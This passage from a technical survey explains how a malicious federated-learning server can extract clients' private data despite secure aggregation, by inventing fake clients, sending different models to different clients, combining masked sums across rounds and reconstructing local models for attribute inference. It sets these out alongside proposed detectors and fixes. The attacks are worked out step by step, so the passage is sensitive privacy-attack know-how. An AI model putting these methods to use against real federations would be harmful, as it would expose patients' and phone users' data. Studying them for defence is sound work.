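A harder test came from Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. They took four attacks that supposedly evade detection, including SEER, and gave clients three checks to run:

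- whether the neurons in a fully connected layer are nearly identical, or their biases neatly ordered or evenly spaced;
- whether the loss on the client's own data has jumped compared with the last model the client trained;
- whether the gradients have suddenly shrunk compared with that model.

The checks caught every attack in all 22 main configurations. With the standard thresholds, they usually raised false alarms in fewer than 1% of honest rounds, but the rate reached 34% in one configuration and 24% in another. Looser thresholds cut those two rates to about 4%, and the checks still caught nearly all the attacks. At 4%, a client would refuse to train in about eight of 200 honest rounds.

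The checks also require the client to keep a copy of its previous model, and the three together took about 12 seconds for ResNet-18 on a data-centre graphics card. The first check would very probably catch the 2026 census attack, because it looks for identical weights, which that attack uses.

### Whether anyone is checking

Diana and colleagues assume that clients apply the parameters they receive without verifying them. This is realistic, because standard FedSGD and FedAvg don't require clients to inspect the model. The detectors from Wang and Li and from Carletti and colleagues are proposals, and neither paper describes a deployed federation that uses one. In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) write that many federated systems that use differential privacy rely heavily on the server's honesty and give clients no way to verify or audit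 it.

A hospital could add such a check to its own software. A phone owner generally can't, because the company that runs the server also writes the app. If that company is the suspected adversary, a check that it wrote and can remove in the next update offers limited protection. Outsiders could still inspect the app, and if they could confirm that the check was running, an attack would be riskier for the company. In the first check that Carletti and colleagues propose, a client that finds tampering stops training and notifies the same server that sent the altered model.

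### Why passing a check is not a guarantee

Detectors recognise signs of tampering that researchers have thought to look for. In 2023, Garov and colleagues showed that clients could detect all the earlier attacks, and presented a new one, SEER, that passed the checks. Carletti and colleagues detected SEER two years later by comparing each model with the one before, but this could not protect updates that clients had already sent. They say future attackers will have to avoid changing the architecture and also keep the model's behaviour consistent with earlier rounds. These constraints make an attack harder, but nobody has proved that they make it impossible.

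The server may also need only one success. If a detector catches 99% of altered models, a server that sends one to each of 10,000 phones would still get about 100 useful updates. The thousands of alarms this would set off might deter a company that cares about its reputation, but might not deter an intruder who has access for a single afternoon.

Detecting every altered model would not make updates private, because updates from unaltered models leak data too. Garov and colleagues found that ordinary training sometimes produces models in which one record dominates the gradient, especially after overfitting, and they regard their ratio as a measure of vulnerability rather than tampering.

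If each client clips its update and adds enough noise before sending it, the differential privacy bound is the same whichever parameters the server chose, so the client doesn't have to check whether the server altered the model.

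## Secure aggregation and what the sum still reveals

Most of the attacks so far start from one client's update. The server doesn't need that update for training, because FedSGD and FedAvg use only the weighted sum over the cohort. Secure aggregation gives the server this sum and hides the individual updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) introduced a protocol, designed with phones in mind, that many later ones build on.

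### Masks that cancel

Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose three clients have updates of 2, 5 and −1. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 4, clients 1 and 3 share 7, and clients 2 and 3 share −3. The lower-numbered client in each pair adds the mask.

| Client | Update | Masks | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
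| 1 | 2 | +4 and +7 | 13 |
| 2 | 5 | −4 and −3 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | −7 and +3 | −5 |

The updates sum to 6, and so do the three messages, because each mask is added in one message and subtracted in another. The server can't recover the individual updates from the messages, because updates of 0, 0 and 6 with masks of 4, 9 and 2 would have produced the same messages. So would any other three updates that sum to 6, with suitable masks.

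For this to hide the updates completely, every mask must be equally likely to take any value, which is impossible if the range of values is unlimited. The clients therefore round their updates to whole numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by some large number $R$. With $R=100$, the messages become 13, 98 and 95, which add up to 206 and leave a remainder of 6.

Each pair of phones needs a mask for every model parameter, and sending all those masks would take far too much data. Instead, each pair agrees on a short secret seed and expands it into masks with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm whose output no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. The phones agree on seeds by Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which each phone publishes one key, keeps another private, and combines its private key with the other phone's public key. The server can relay the public keys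 without learning the seeds.

### Clients that drop out

Phones often lose their connection. If client 3 drops out before sending its message, the server holds 13 and −2, which sum to 11, although the updates from clients 1 and 2 sum to 7. The difference of 4 comes from the masks that clients 1 and 2 share with client 3.

To remove those masks, the server needs client 3's private key, so each client gives the others shares of its key in advance, using Shamir's secret sharing. This method splits a secret into $n$ shares so that any $t$ of them reveal it but $t-1$ reveal nothing. With $t=2$, the secret can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on the line. Two points determine the line, but a single point is consistent with every possible crossing. When client 3 drops out, the survivors send the server their shares of its key, and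 the server reconstructs the key, recomputes the masks and subtracts the 4.

Rebuilding a client's masks can expose its update if the client was only slow. If client 3's −5 arrives after the server has rebuilt its masks of −7 and +3, the server can compute $-5+7-3=-1$, which is client 3's update. A malicious server could get the same result by falsely announcing that client 3 had dropped out.

Bonawitz and colleagues therefore had each client add a private mask as well, and hand out shares of that mask's seed too. If client 3's private mask is 8, it sends 3 instead of −5. For each client, the survivors reveal shares of either the key behind its pairwise masks (if it dropped out) or the seed of its private mask (if it didn't), but never both. If client 3's message arrives late, the server can remove the pairwise masks but is left with 7, which is the update plus the private mask.

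A malicious server might still tell half the clients that client 3 had dropped out and the other half that it hadn't, and so collect both kinds of shares. To prevent this, each client signs the list of survivors it has received, and no client reveals anything until it has seen at least $t$ signatures on the same list. An honest client signs only one list, but a client working for the server may sign two. If $n_C$ of the $n$ clients are working for the server, it can collect at most $n+n_C$ signatures, and it needs $2t$ to get two conflicting lists approved. The protocol is therefore safe when

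$$2t>n+n_C .$$

With 1,000 clients and $t=667$, the sum the server learns always includes at least 334 honest clients, even if the server controls 333 of them. The protocol can also finish if up to 333 clients drop out.

### What the proof covers

Bonawitz and colleagues proved their result with a simulator, the standard method for secure computation. The simulator can fake everything seen by an honest-but-curious server and any group of fewer than $t$ clients that share everything with it, using only those clients' updates and the sum of everyone else's.

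They proved a similar result for a malicious server, under stronger assumptions. One is that a hash function behaves like a perfectly random function, a common idealisation in cryptography. Another is that the clients have authentic keys, which requires a directory that ties each public key to a known client and that the server can't forge. Without one, the server could impersonate every other client in the key exchange, receive all the shares of the victim's secrets, and unmask the victim's update.

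These guarantees add modestly to communication. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit parameters, a phone sends and receives 1.73 times as much data as it would by uploading the plain update. Client dropouts greatly increase the server's computation. In a test with 1,000 clients and 100,000 parameters, the server needed about five seconds of computing when nobody dropped out and almost seven minutes when 30% did, because it had to regenerate every mask that the missing clients shared with the remaining ones.

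Many later protocols reduce this work or the number of times a phone must respond. *DisAgg* (2026) lists several, including LightSecAgg, which lets the server reconstruct the survivors' combined mask directly, and Flamingo, which reuses one setup over many rounds and has a small committee of clients do the unmasking. *Willow* (2024), by Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, removes the need for phones to wait for one another. If ten phones check in per second, gathering 10,000 takes over 15 minutes, and the earliest may have dropped out by then. In Willow, each phone sends one encrypted message whenever it is ready. The server adds the messages while they are still encrypted, and a committee helps it decrypt the total. *OPA* (2024) also needs only one message per client, and it avoids Willow's setup phase for the committee.

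Willow's server needs a committee's help to decrypt a total. If it could decrypt on its own, it could also decrypt a total that left out one phone, then subtract that from the full total to get the phone's contribution. Willow's guarantee therefore depends on an honest majority in the committee. To protect against a malicious server, Willow adds verifiers, who check that no phone's message counts more than once.

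*WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) identified a gap in Willow's security proof. The proofs that accompany clients' encrypted messages needed a stronger property than the original analysis required, to rule out attacks that use correlated messages. The WillowFold version closes the gap and handles 8 million clients, with a check that takes less than a second.

### Subtracting what the server knows

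All these protocols guarantee that the server learns nothing beyond the sum, but none of them limits what the sum reveals. In the example, a server that knows the updates of clients 1 and 2 can recover client 3's update by computing $6-2-5=-1$. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the protocol hides how the sum divides among the clients that aren't helping the server.

Leakage from the sum is a realistic problem in a federation of a few hospitals. If two hospitals train a model together and one of them runs the server, secure aggregation gives the other no protection. With three, the hospital that runs the server learns the sum of the other two hospitals' updates. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) showed that the server can also compare sums from rounds with different cohorts.

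The server can sometimes recover records from the sum without separating the clients. When clients run FedSGD, the sum of their gradients, each weighted by its client's number of examples, is the gradient of one large batch containing all their records. An attack that recovers records from a large batch therefore works on the sum. The 2025 attack SPEAR++ recovered every batch of 150 records from a layer with 4,000 neurons. If ten hospitals each used 15 records in a round, secure aggregation would combine their updates into the gradient of a batch of that size. The server would get the patients' records without learning which hospital each came from.

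Secure aggregation does not always hide which records came from the same client. *SRATTA* (2023) describes an attack on federations of institutions that use FedAvg to train a model with a fully connected first layer. Using only the aggregated models, the attack recovers training records and groups those from the same client. If the clients are hospitals, anyone who can trace one record to its hospital can then trace the whole group.

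Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that a server using their protocol on keyboard data would still learn that someone in the cohort had typed a given word, though not who. This protects users well when the word is ordinary, but a home address or rare surname often identifies the person who typed it.

The same issue arises outside neural networks. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes a joint analysis of blood donors' cells across institutions that uses secure aggregation. Because secure aggregation, in the paper's words, "does not by itself bound" what the released result reveals about a donor, the researchers tested separately for membership inference. Their test relies on the result tending to fit the data of donors who were included more closely than the data of other donors.

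### Telling two updates apart

In *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) studied how well the other clients' updates hide one client's update when the server doesn't know those other updates. They treated the sum of the others' updates as if it were noise added for privacy. In their test, the server has two candidate updates for a client and must decide from the sum of all the updates which one the client sent.

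In this attack, the server follows the protocol and sees a single round. It knows the model it sent out and can train on similar data, so it simulates 25,000 client updates and uses their average and variation to estimate what the other clients' total should look like. It then subtracts each candidate update from the real sum and checks which remainder better matches that estimate.

The tests used cohorts of 60, 70 and 90 clients, which trained a one-layer network on either census records (210 parameters) or handwritten digits (7,850 parameters). The attack's false positive and false negative rates could both be as low as 0.5% on the census records, and even lower on the digits. Ngo and colleagues cite a standard by which rates of 7% already count as no privacy. Increasing the cohort from 60 to 90 clients improved privacy only marginally.

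The cause is the number of parameters. Suppose a typical entry in an update has size at most $r$. Two updates can then differ by $2r$ in every parameter, while the updates of $n$ other clients add up to noise of about $r\sqrt n$ in each. A single parameter therefore gives the server very weak evidence, a gap of only $2/\sqrt n$ times the noise. But the server has $d$ parameters, and their evidence accumulates in proportion to $\sqrt d$. For the two updates that are easiest to tell apart, the total gap, measured in units of the noise, is

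$$\Delta\;\ge\;2\sqrt{d/n}.$$

If the noise follows a bell curve and the server makes its two error rates equal, it guesses wrong 31% of the time at $\Delta=1$, about 7% at $\Delta=3$, and about 0.6% at $\Delta=5$. To keep $\Delta$ to 1, a round needs at least four times as many clients as the model has parameters. A model with a million parameters would need 4 million clients, but federated learning on phones has typically used 50 to 5,000 per round. Splitting the model into small pieces and aggregating each separately doesn't help, because the privacy losses from the pieces add up.

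This test gave the server an easier task than most real attacks would. The server had two exact candidates, and the researchers had chosen them from thousands of simulated updates as the pair that was easiest to tell apart. They also left out the rounding that real protocols use, which can add a little protection. To find out whether one patient's record was in a hospital's training data, a server would have to distinguish between two updates that differ far less. But a formal guarantee has to cover the worst pair too, and some of the test's conditions favoured the clients, since their updates were independent of one another and the server saw only the first round.

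### Average leakage

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, reached a more encouraging result with a different measure. Mutual information is the average amount, in bits or similar units, that seeing one thing tells you about another. They proved that when $N$ clients run FedSGD with batches of $B$ records, the mutual information between one client's update and the sum in one round is at most

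$$\frac{C\,d^*}{(N-1)B}+\frac{d^*}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1}.$$

Here $d^*$ is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary, which can be much smaller than the number of parameters, and $C$ is a constant that depends on how the gradients are distributed. Both terms are roughly proportional to $1/N$, so doubling the number of clients about halves the bound. Over $T$ rounds, the bound is $T$ times as large.

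Their experiments followed the same pattern. When 20 clients trained a convolutional network on small photographs, the estimated leak fell below 5% of the information in a client's batch. The proof assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution. It also makes an assumption about the gradients, and Elkordy and colleagues acknowledge that the usual theory supports this assumption only for smooth loss functions. Deep networks that use ReLU do not have smooth loss functions.

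The bound can still be large. If the gradients vary in 100,000 directions and 100 clients take part, the second term alone allows about 725 bits of leakage per round. Elkordy's bound and Ngo's attack both depend on the ratio of the model's size to the number of clients, and that ratio is high in most federations.

A limit on the average leak also doesn't guarantee privacy for any particular person. Suppose the sum usually reveals nothing about a client's data, but one time in a thousand the data includes an unusual record of 10,000 bits, which the sum reveals completely. The average leak is only about 10 bits, yet the person with that record has no privacy. Similarly, a leak of 5% of the information in a batch of 20 pictures could reveal a little about each picture or all of one. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its limit applies to every possible dataset.

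### Other clients' updates as noise

As Zhang and colleagues showed, the other clients' updates can supply the noise that differential privacy needs only if they vary in every direction in which one client's update could change, and large networks almost never meet this condition.

Ngo and colleagues examined cases in which the other clients' updates behave like good noise, with every parameter varying independently and following a known distribution. This let them calculate the exact privacy guarantee instead of attacking the system. The sum satisfied differential privacy, but for a fixed $\varepsilon$ the failure allowance $\delta$ rose rapidly as the model grew, even from 10 to 40 parameters.

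Zhang's and Elkordy's groups both suggest that clients rely on the randomness already in the sum and add only as much noise as is still needed. This would make models more accurate, but someone would have to establish how much randomness the other clients contribute. A server that controls some of those clients has their exact updates, so those updates add no randomness that protects against it. If clients add enough noise of their own before masking, as in the systems that Heikkilä (2024) analyses in *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on how the other clients' data varies.

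### Invented clients

A malicious server that can create fake clients can learn a real client's update from the sum. For example, it can select one real phone and 999 simulated phones whose updates are all zero. The protocol then runs correctly, and the sum is the real phone's update.

Bonawitz and colleagues require a key directory partly to stop the server from simulating clients. But the directory only ties each key to a registered identity, so a server that can register 999 identities has 999 valid keys. In a cohort of 1,000, $n_C$ would then be 999 and $2t$ would have to exceed 1,999, so their proof would apply only if $t$ were all 1,000 clients. Even then, it would guarantee only that the sum includes at least one honest client. A server would find it hard to invent participants in a federation of ten hospitals that know one another. But a phone has no practical way to check that the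 other phones in its cohort are real, and the company that runs the server may also run the accounts.

One fix is to prevent the server from choosing the participants. In Flamingo, clients determine who takes part using public randomness that the server can't control. If 10% of the registered identities are fake, a random cohort of 1,000 will contain about 100 fakes, well below the 333 that the original protocol can tolerate at $t=667$. This works only if the server can't register identities in bulk.

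Willow gives up these protections to make participation easier. Bell-Clark and colleagues consider it unrealistic to maintain a key directory for all phones and fix the list of participants in advance, so only the committee members need registered keys. Their security proof allows an attacker to control all but one of the contributing clients, and in that case the sum reveals the last client's data. They acknowledge that the design allows attacks with invented clients. Any phone can join at any time, which makes Willow practical for millions of phones but also makes it easier for the server to fill a cohort with fake clients.

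Fake clients also weaken systems in which clients share the work of adding noise, because they can leave out their share of the noise. Takagi and Hasegawa argue that protocols which trust the server to choose an honest majority don't protect against a server that selects its own clients, and they propose secure hardware audited by randomly chosen phones.

### Different models for different clients

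A server can isolate one client's update even when every other client in the cohort is real and honest. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that the server only has to send different models to different clients.

Suppose the updates of 2, 5 and −1 are changes to one weight in the network's first layer. To isolate client 1's update, the server sends client 1 the real model and sends clients 2 and 3 a version whose first-layer neurons have such low biases that they never fire. Clients 2 and 3 therefore compute an update of 0 for that weight. With the same masks as before, the clients send 13, −7 and −4. The masks cancel and the sum is 2, which is client 1's update.

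Adding more clients makes no difference, because the other clients' updates are all zero. Pasquini and colleagues' attacks work equally well against any secure aggregation protocol, since they don't rely on breaking the cryptography. The researchers blame the way federated learning uses secure aggregation, particularly that clients don't validate the parameters they receive, and conclude that existing systems offered a "false sense of security".

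The consistency check in the 2017 protocol doesn't detect this, because the clients sign a list of survivors and not the model. One repair that needs little extra computation is to make the masks depend on the model. Before expanding a shared seed into masks, each client mixes in a hash of the model it received, a short fingerprint that changes if any parameter changes. Two clients then get matching masks only if they received the same model. In the example, client 3 has a different model from client 1, so it might subtract 9 where client 1 added 7. The masks would no longer cancel, and the server would get a random number instead of the sum. Clients could also compare signed fingerprints before sending anything.

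The tampering checks that Carletti and colleagues tested might also help, since a model with a dead first layer would probably trigger at least one of them. Any alarm would come from clients 2 and 3, whose data is not at risk, so it would protect client 1 only if those clients stopped the round.

Matching fingerprints prove that every client received the same model, but the server may have altered that model for everyone. In FedSGD, for example, the module from *Robbing the Fed* can isolate records in the summed gradient just as it can in a single client's gradient, if it has enough neurons. Secure aggregation would still hide which client each record came from, unless the record's contents identified the client.

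## What the server learns over many rounds

Secure aggregation's guarantee covers only one round, and most of the attacks described so far use a single update. But training usually lasts for hundreds or thousands of rounds, and a hospital may take part in all of them. Without secure aggregation, the server can match each of the hospital's updates to the model it sent out and work out the model the hospital would have trained alone. Even with secure aggregation, it can compare sums from different cohorts and sometimes recover the individual updates.

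### A client's own best model

Least squares, the standard way to fit a straight-line rule, shows this most clearly. A model with $d$ parameters predicts an outcome $y$ from $d$ inputs $x$ by computing $w\cdot x$, and the loss on a record is half the squared error. If the client computes its gradient on all $n$ of its records at once, the gradient is

$$g(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i\,(w\cdot x_i-y_i)=Aw-b,$$

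$$\text{where}\quad A=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_ix_i^{\top}\quad\text{and}\quad b=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_ix_i .$$

$A$ is a $d\times d$ table of numbers and $b$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Both depend only on the client's records, so they are the same for every model the server sends. Suppose the server collects gradients at $d+1$ models, $w_0$ to $w_d$. Subtracting $g(w_0)$ from each of the others cancels $b$ and gives $g(w_i)-g(w_0)=A(w_i-w_0)$. If the $d$ differences between models point in independent directions, these equations determine $A$, and then $b=Aw_0-g(w_0)$. If the records vary enough for $A$ to have an inverse, the gradient is zero at exactly one model, $w^*=A^{-1}b$, which has the lowest loss on this client's records.

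With one parameter, the server needs only two rounds to work out the client's best model. Suppose the client has two records, $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$, written as (input, outcome). At $w=0$ its gradient is $\tfrac12[1\times(0-2)+2\times(0-3)]=-4$. At $w=1$ it is $\tfrac12[1\times(1-2)+2\times(2-3)]=-1.5$. The gradient has the form $Aw-b$. It rose by 2.5 when $w$ rose by 1, so $A=2.5$, and it was $-4$ at $w=0$, so $b=4$. The client's best model is therefore $b/A=4/2.5=1.6$, although the server never sent 1.6 and the client never reached it.

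This does not give the server the separate records. A client with the records $(1,4)$ and $(2,2)$ has the same $A$ and $b$, so it would send the same gradient at every $w$, and the server could not tell the two clients apart however many rounds it ran.

$A$ and $b$ can still be sensitive. Most such models include an intercept, an input that always equals 1, so $A$ contains the average of every other input. If one input is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, the server learns what share of the hospital's patients smoke. If the hospital later adds one patient and the server works out $A$ again, it can multiply each version by its number of patients and subtract the old result from the new one. The intercept row of the difference contains the new patient's inputs.

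Extra local training does not prevent the attack. With a learning rate of 0.1 and two steps on both records, the client in the example moves from 0 to 0.7 and from 1 to 1.2625. The updates, +0.7 and +0.2625, still lie on a straight line, which falls by 0.4375 for each unit of $w$ and reaches zero at 1.6. The server doesn't need to know the learning rate or the number of steps. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (Diana, Marfoq and colleagues, 2024) proves that $d+1$ exchanges are enough for any number of local steps, as long as each step uses all the client's records. The paper also constructs a federation in which some client must take part about $d$ times before the model can be learned at all, so ordinary training there lasts about as long as the attack needs.

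Random batches add noise to each update, but the server can reduce the resulting error by fitting the line to more than $d+1$ rounds. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds. The proof assumes many clients, so that the models the server sends hardly depend on this client's earlier updates. The models must also differ enough from one another. Late in training, the global model barely moves between rounds, so small errors in the gradients become large errors in $A$. In a test with 11 parameters, Diana and colleagues avoided this by using 12 rounds spaced 20 apart.

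### Reconstructing the best model of a neural network

A neural network's gradient isn't linear in its parameters, but a client still has no reason to change a model that already fits its data as well as possible. *Local Model Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning and their Uses* (Driouich, Neglia and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to build an attack for any kind of model. The server trains a second network to predict the client's update from the model the client received, then searches for the model with the smallest predicted update.

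They tested the attack on federations of 10 clients that trained small fully connected networks for 1,000 rounds, of which the server used only 100. They scored how closely the reconstructed model resembled the client's true best model, with 100 for a perfect match. The reconstructed model scored 84 on airline prices and 88 on census records, compared with 71 and 69 for the last model the client had returned. The attack helped little on photographs of faces, where the scores were 57 and 55.

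A client's best model is useful to an attacker because it fits the peculiarities of that client's data, whereas the global model averages over all clients' data. Suppose an insurer runs the server and knows most of a patient's record, including the bill, but not whether the patient smokes. In an attack called *attribute inference*, the insurer can run the hospital's model on the record with "smoker" and then with "non-smoker", and guess whichever value predicts the bill better.

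Diana and colleagues proved a lower limit on how often it succeeds in least squares. If the model's mean squared error on the client's records is $E$, and its weight on a yes-or-no attribute is $\theta_s$, the server guesses correctly for at least

$$1-\frac{4E}{\theta_s^2}$$

of the records. A wrong guess is possible only if the model misses that record's outcome by at least half of $\theta_s$, and a model with a small average error can't miss many outcomes by that much. If smoking adds 20,000 dollars to the predicted bill and the typical error is 5,000, the server is right at least 75% of the time. If the typical error is 10,000, the limit falls to zero and guarantees nothing.

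The attack was tested on neural networks that predicted income or medical charges. A malicious server could do much better by sending the client a slightly adjusted copy of its own last model instead of the global one. The client then unknowingly trains alone, and its model moves towards the one that best fits its own data. The table gives the share of correct guesses.

| What the server used | Gender, Louisiana census | Gender, US census | Smoking, insurance records |
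|---|---|---|---|
| Matching gradients to the updates | 60.4% | 55.0% | 87.3% |
| The last model the client returned | 75.3% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| 50 extra rounds of the client training alone | 94.3% | 78.1% | 96.8% |
| The client's true best model | 94.3% | 78.3% | 96.8% |

Since most people don't smoke, a guesser who always answered "non-smoker" would do well on the insurance records. The researchers also divided the Louisiana records so that gender and income were more strongly linked within each client, which makes the attack easier. On the US census records, an honest-but-curious server did little better than a coin toss. The results were also specific to networks that predict quantities. When the network sorted people into categories, the older gradient attacks did better in preliminary experiments.

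The server can infer some of this information from the global model alone, which everyone in the federation has. In tests by Driouich and colleagues, that model let the server guess gender from census records correctly 61.3% of the time, and the reconstructed model raised this to 73.1%. An older attack that matched gradients reached 67.6%, but its accuracy fell steadily as clients held more data, while the new attack's accuracy stayed about the same. Large batches and extra local steps weaken gradient matching, but they did not protect clients from the new attack.

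The reconstructed model also helped the server work out which client held a given record, which could reveal where a patient was treated. Choosing among 10 candidates, the server identified the right client for 79.4% of the census records, compared with 77.6% for an older method.

The malicious version may be hard for clients to notice. The model the server sends back looks like a normally trained one, and the client's loss on its own data falls, whereas the check proposed by Carletti and colleagues looks for a jump in loss. The server can also spread out the altered rounds, so that the client sees the global model in the rounds between them.

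### Parameters that clients never send

In *personalised* training, clients share only part of the model and keep the rest on their devices. A music app might have a shared list of numbers $v_i$ for each song and a private list $u$ for each listener, and predict that the listener likes song $i$ if $u\cdot v_i$ is positive. The phone sends changes to the $v_i$ but never sends $u$.

London showed in *PAC Identifiability in Federated Personalization* (2020) that the server can recover the direction of $u$ anyway. The gradient for a song's list is $u$ multiplied by a single number, whose sign depends on whether the listener liked the song. A malicious server sets every song's list to zero, which makes that number the same size for every song. This also keeps $u$ from changing, because the gradient for $u$ is proportional to the song lists.

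Suppose $u=(3,-1)$, the learning rate is 0.1, and the phone trains on three songs, one of which the listener liked. In the simplest version of the loss, the three updates are $(0.3,-0.1)$, $(-0.3,0.1)$ and $(-0.3,0.1)$. People like fewer than half the songs they hear, so the more common update must point in the opposite direction to $u$. The server can reverse it to get $(0.3,-0.1)$, which points in the same direction as $u$ and so gives the same prediction for every song in the catalogue.

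The server needs fewer rounds to identify listeners with narrower tastes. With 10 songs per round, London's formula gives two rounds for 99% confidence if the listener likes 10% of songs, and 24 rounds if the listener likes 40%.

If the phone adds random noise to each update, the server can average the updates over more rounds until the noise mostly cancels. Noise that hides a single update may not hide what 1,000 updates have in common, which is why differential privacy adds up the privacy loss over all rounds. London acknowledges that a client could easily detect this attack, since every song's list is zero, and that secure computation might prevent it.

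### Combining masked sums

Secure aggregation would stop all of these attacks in their simple form, because the server would no longer see any single client's updates. But the cohort usually changes from round to round. Suppose the three clients' updates stay at 2, 5 and −1 for three rounds, and a different pair of clients takes part in each round.

| Round | Cohort | Sum the server learns |
|---|---|---|
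| 1 | Clients 1 and 2 | 7 |
| 2 | Clients 2 and 3 | 4 |
| 3 | Clients 1 and 3 | 1 |

Each client appears in two of the sums, so the three sums add up to twice the total of all the updates. The total is therefore $12/2=6$. Subtracting each sum from the total gives the absent client's update: $6-4=2$, $6-1=5$ and $6-7=-1$. The server recovers all three updates even though the masking worked in every round.

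In general, the server can write the attendance record as a table $P$ with a row for each round and a column for each client, with 1 where the client took part and 0 where it didn't. If $X$ holds one update per row, the sums are

$$S=PX .$$

If the columns of $P$ are linearly independent, the server can solve for $X$. This requires at least as many rounds as there are clients. The same $P$ applies to every parameter, so a large model needs no more rounds than a small one.

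So and colleagues proved that random selection produces such a table almost every time. If each cohort is a random set that includes a constant fraction of the $N$ clients and leaves out a constant fraction, $N$ rounds expose every local model with probability at least $1-2e^{-c'N}$, where $c'$ is a constant that depends on those fractions. The chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the number of clients grows. For the case in which each client joins independently, their formula gives a probability of about 99.9% with 120 clients and a 10% chance of joining each round.

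The theorem assumes the clients' models don't change from round to round. If each update in the example shrank by a tenth each round, the sums would be 7, 3.6 and 0.81, and the server would calculate updates of about 2.1, 4.9 and −1.3. If each update halved every round, the server would calculate about 2.6, 4.4 and −2.4, and its error for client 3 would be larger in magnitude than client 3's original update.

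So and colleagues tested a federation of 40 clients that trained a network on handwritten digits, with eight clients in each round. After 260 rounds, when the model had settled, they combined the next 40 sums. The average squared error in the recovered local models was 0.17% of the squared size of the models, so a typical error was about 4% of a model's size. Late in training, however, every local model is close to the global one, which the server already has. An error of that size could be larger than a client's update, so this result doesn't show how much of each client's contribution the server recovered.

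### Working out who took part

The server normally knows which clients sent masked messages, because it relays them. A system could hide this, for example with an anonymising network. But Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021) showed in *Gradient Disaggregation* that the server can sometimes work out which clients took part in each round from the sums, with help from routine device statistics. Operators of phone federations collect these statistics to check, for example, that training isn't draining batteries.

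Suppose four clients take part in pairs over four rounds: clients 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 4 and 1. The server receives only the four sums, but it can detect that, for every parameter, the sums from rounds 1 and 3 add up to the same total as those from rounds 2 and 4. Unless this is a coincidence, each client must have attended as many of rounds 1 and 3 as of rounds 2 and 4. This rules out, for example, a client that attended only rounds 1 and 3. Only six attendance patterns remain: the four true ones, attending every round, and attending none.

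If the statistics show that a phone trained twice, this rules out the last two patterns. If they show that it trained twice in the first two rounds, the phone must be client 2. The server still needs more rounds to separate the updates, because the fourth sum here follows from the other three.

With many clients, this search becomes large, so Lam and colleagues used a standard optimisation program. They assumed that the server knew how many times each client had trained in every block of 10 rounds. With simulated updates and a tenth of 1,024 clients taking part in each round, the attack recovered the full record of who took part from 2,048 rounds, but none of it from 1,024 rounds. With 512 clients and 2,048 rounds, it recovered the full record even when half of the counts were missing. The attack was harder when more clients took part in each round. With 40% of the 1,024 clients in each round,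 the program ran out of time even with 5,120 rounds.

Most of these tests assume that the server keeps sending the same model. This requires a malicious server, although Lam and colleagues point out that it would need only limited control over when the model changes. With the model held fixed, the attack usually recovered the full record of who took part, even when 100 clients ran FedAvg for many passes over their data. The differences between a client's updates act as noise, but a larger model helps the server overcome it because each parameter adds evidence about who took part.

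When an honest server updated the model every round, the attack worked only in some settings. With 100 clients holding 64 images each, batches of eight and a small learning rate, it recovered the full record when clients made one or two passes over their data, 30% of it after four passes, and nothing after eight. With a learning rate ten times larger, it typically failed even when clients made only a few passes.

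Separating the updates greatly improved the attacks that followed. When each client trained a small fully connected network on one image, gradient matching on the sum of 32 clients' gradients gave a best reconstruction of 6.1 decibels, which is useless. After separation, the reconstruction reached 36.5 decibels, as good as for a single client. With 100 clients running FedAvg, separation gave 18.6 decibels, compared with 13.3 for an unseparated sum of 10 clients and 16.0 for a single update. The result was better than for a single update because the server recovers a client's average update over many rounds, which is less noisy than any one update.

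Separating the sum into individual updates also lets the server match data to clients. In another test, the server tried to detect whether a client's photographs included people of a particular race. The attack quickly became less accurate as the sum covered more clients, but it stayed accurate when the server separated the updates. If a device's statistics carry an identifier, as they did in the Gboard logs that Suliman and colleagues intercepted, the server could then link the result to that device.

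Lam and colleagues suggest that operators collect fewer statistics, or add noise to the statistics or the updates. Most later attacks use a different approach, according to the survey *Dealing Doubt* (2024). A server that can alter the model can often isolate a client or a record in one round instead of hundreds, as in the attack by Pasquini and colleagues.

### Twelve hospitals and millions of phones

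Combining sums is a realistic threat only if the server sees enough rounds relative to the number of clients. Google has trained a Gboard model over 3,000 rounds with 8.5 million contributing devices. For each parameter, this gives the server 3,000 equations with 8.5 million unknowns, so it could not solve for every phone's update even if those updates stayed the same across rounds. It might still isolate a particular phone if two cohorts differed only by that phone, but random cohorts of thousands drawn from millions will almost never match so closely.

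A malicious server can do this deliberately by running a round with a chosen cohort, then another with the same cohort minus one phone. The difference between the two sums is approximately that phone's update. The difference is exact if the server sends the same model both times and the phones use all their data in each step. The ratio of rounds to clients therefore protects phones only against a server that selects cohorts honestly.

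If 12 hospitals train a model together for a hundred rounds, the server has far more equations than unknowns, so random errors partly average out. The hospitals' records also change slowly, and the server knows exactly which hospitals took part. The hospitals may be protected only if all 12 take part in every round, because each sum then covers the same 12 hospitals and the server cannot separate their updates. But if one hospital's computer is down for a single round, the server can subtract that round's sum from the next full one and get roughly that hospital's update.

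### Early and late in training

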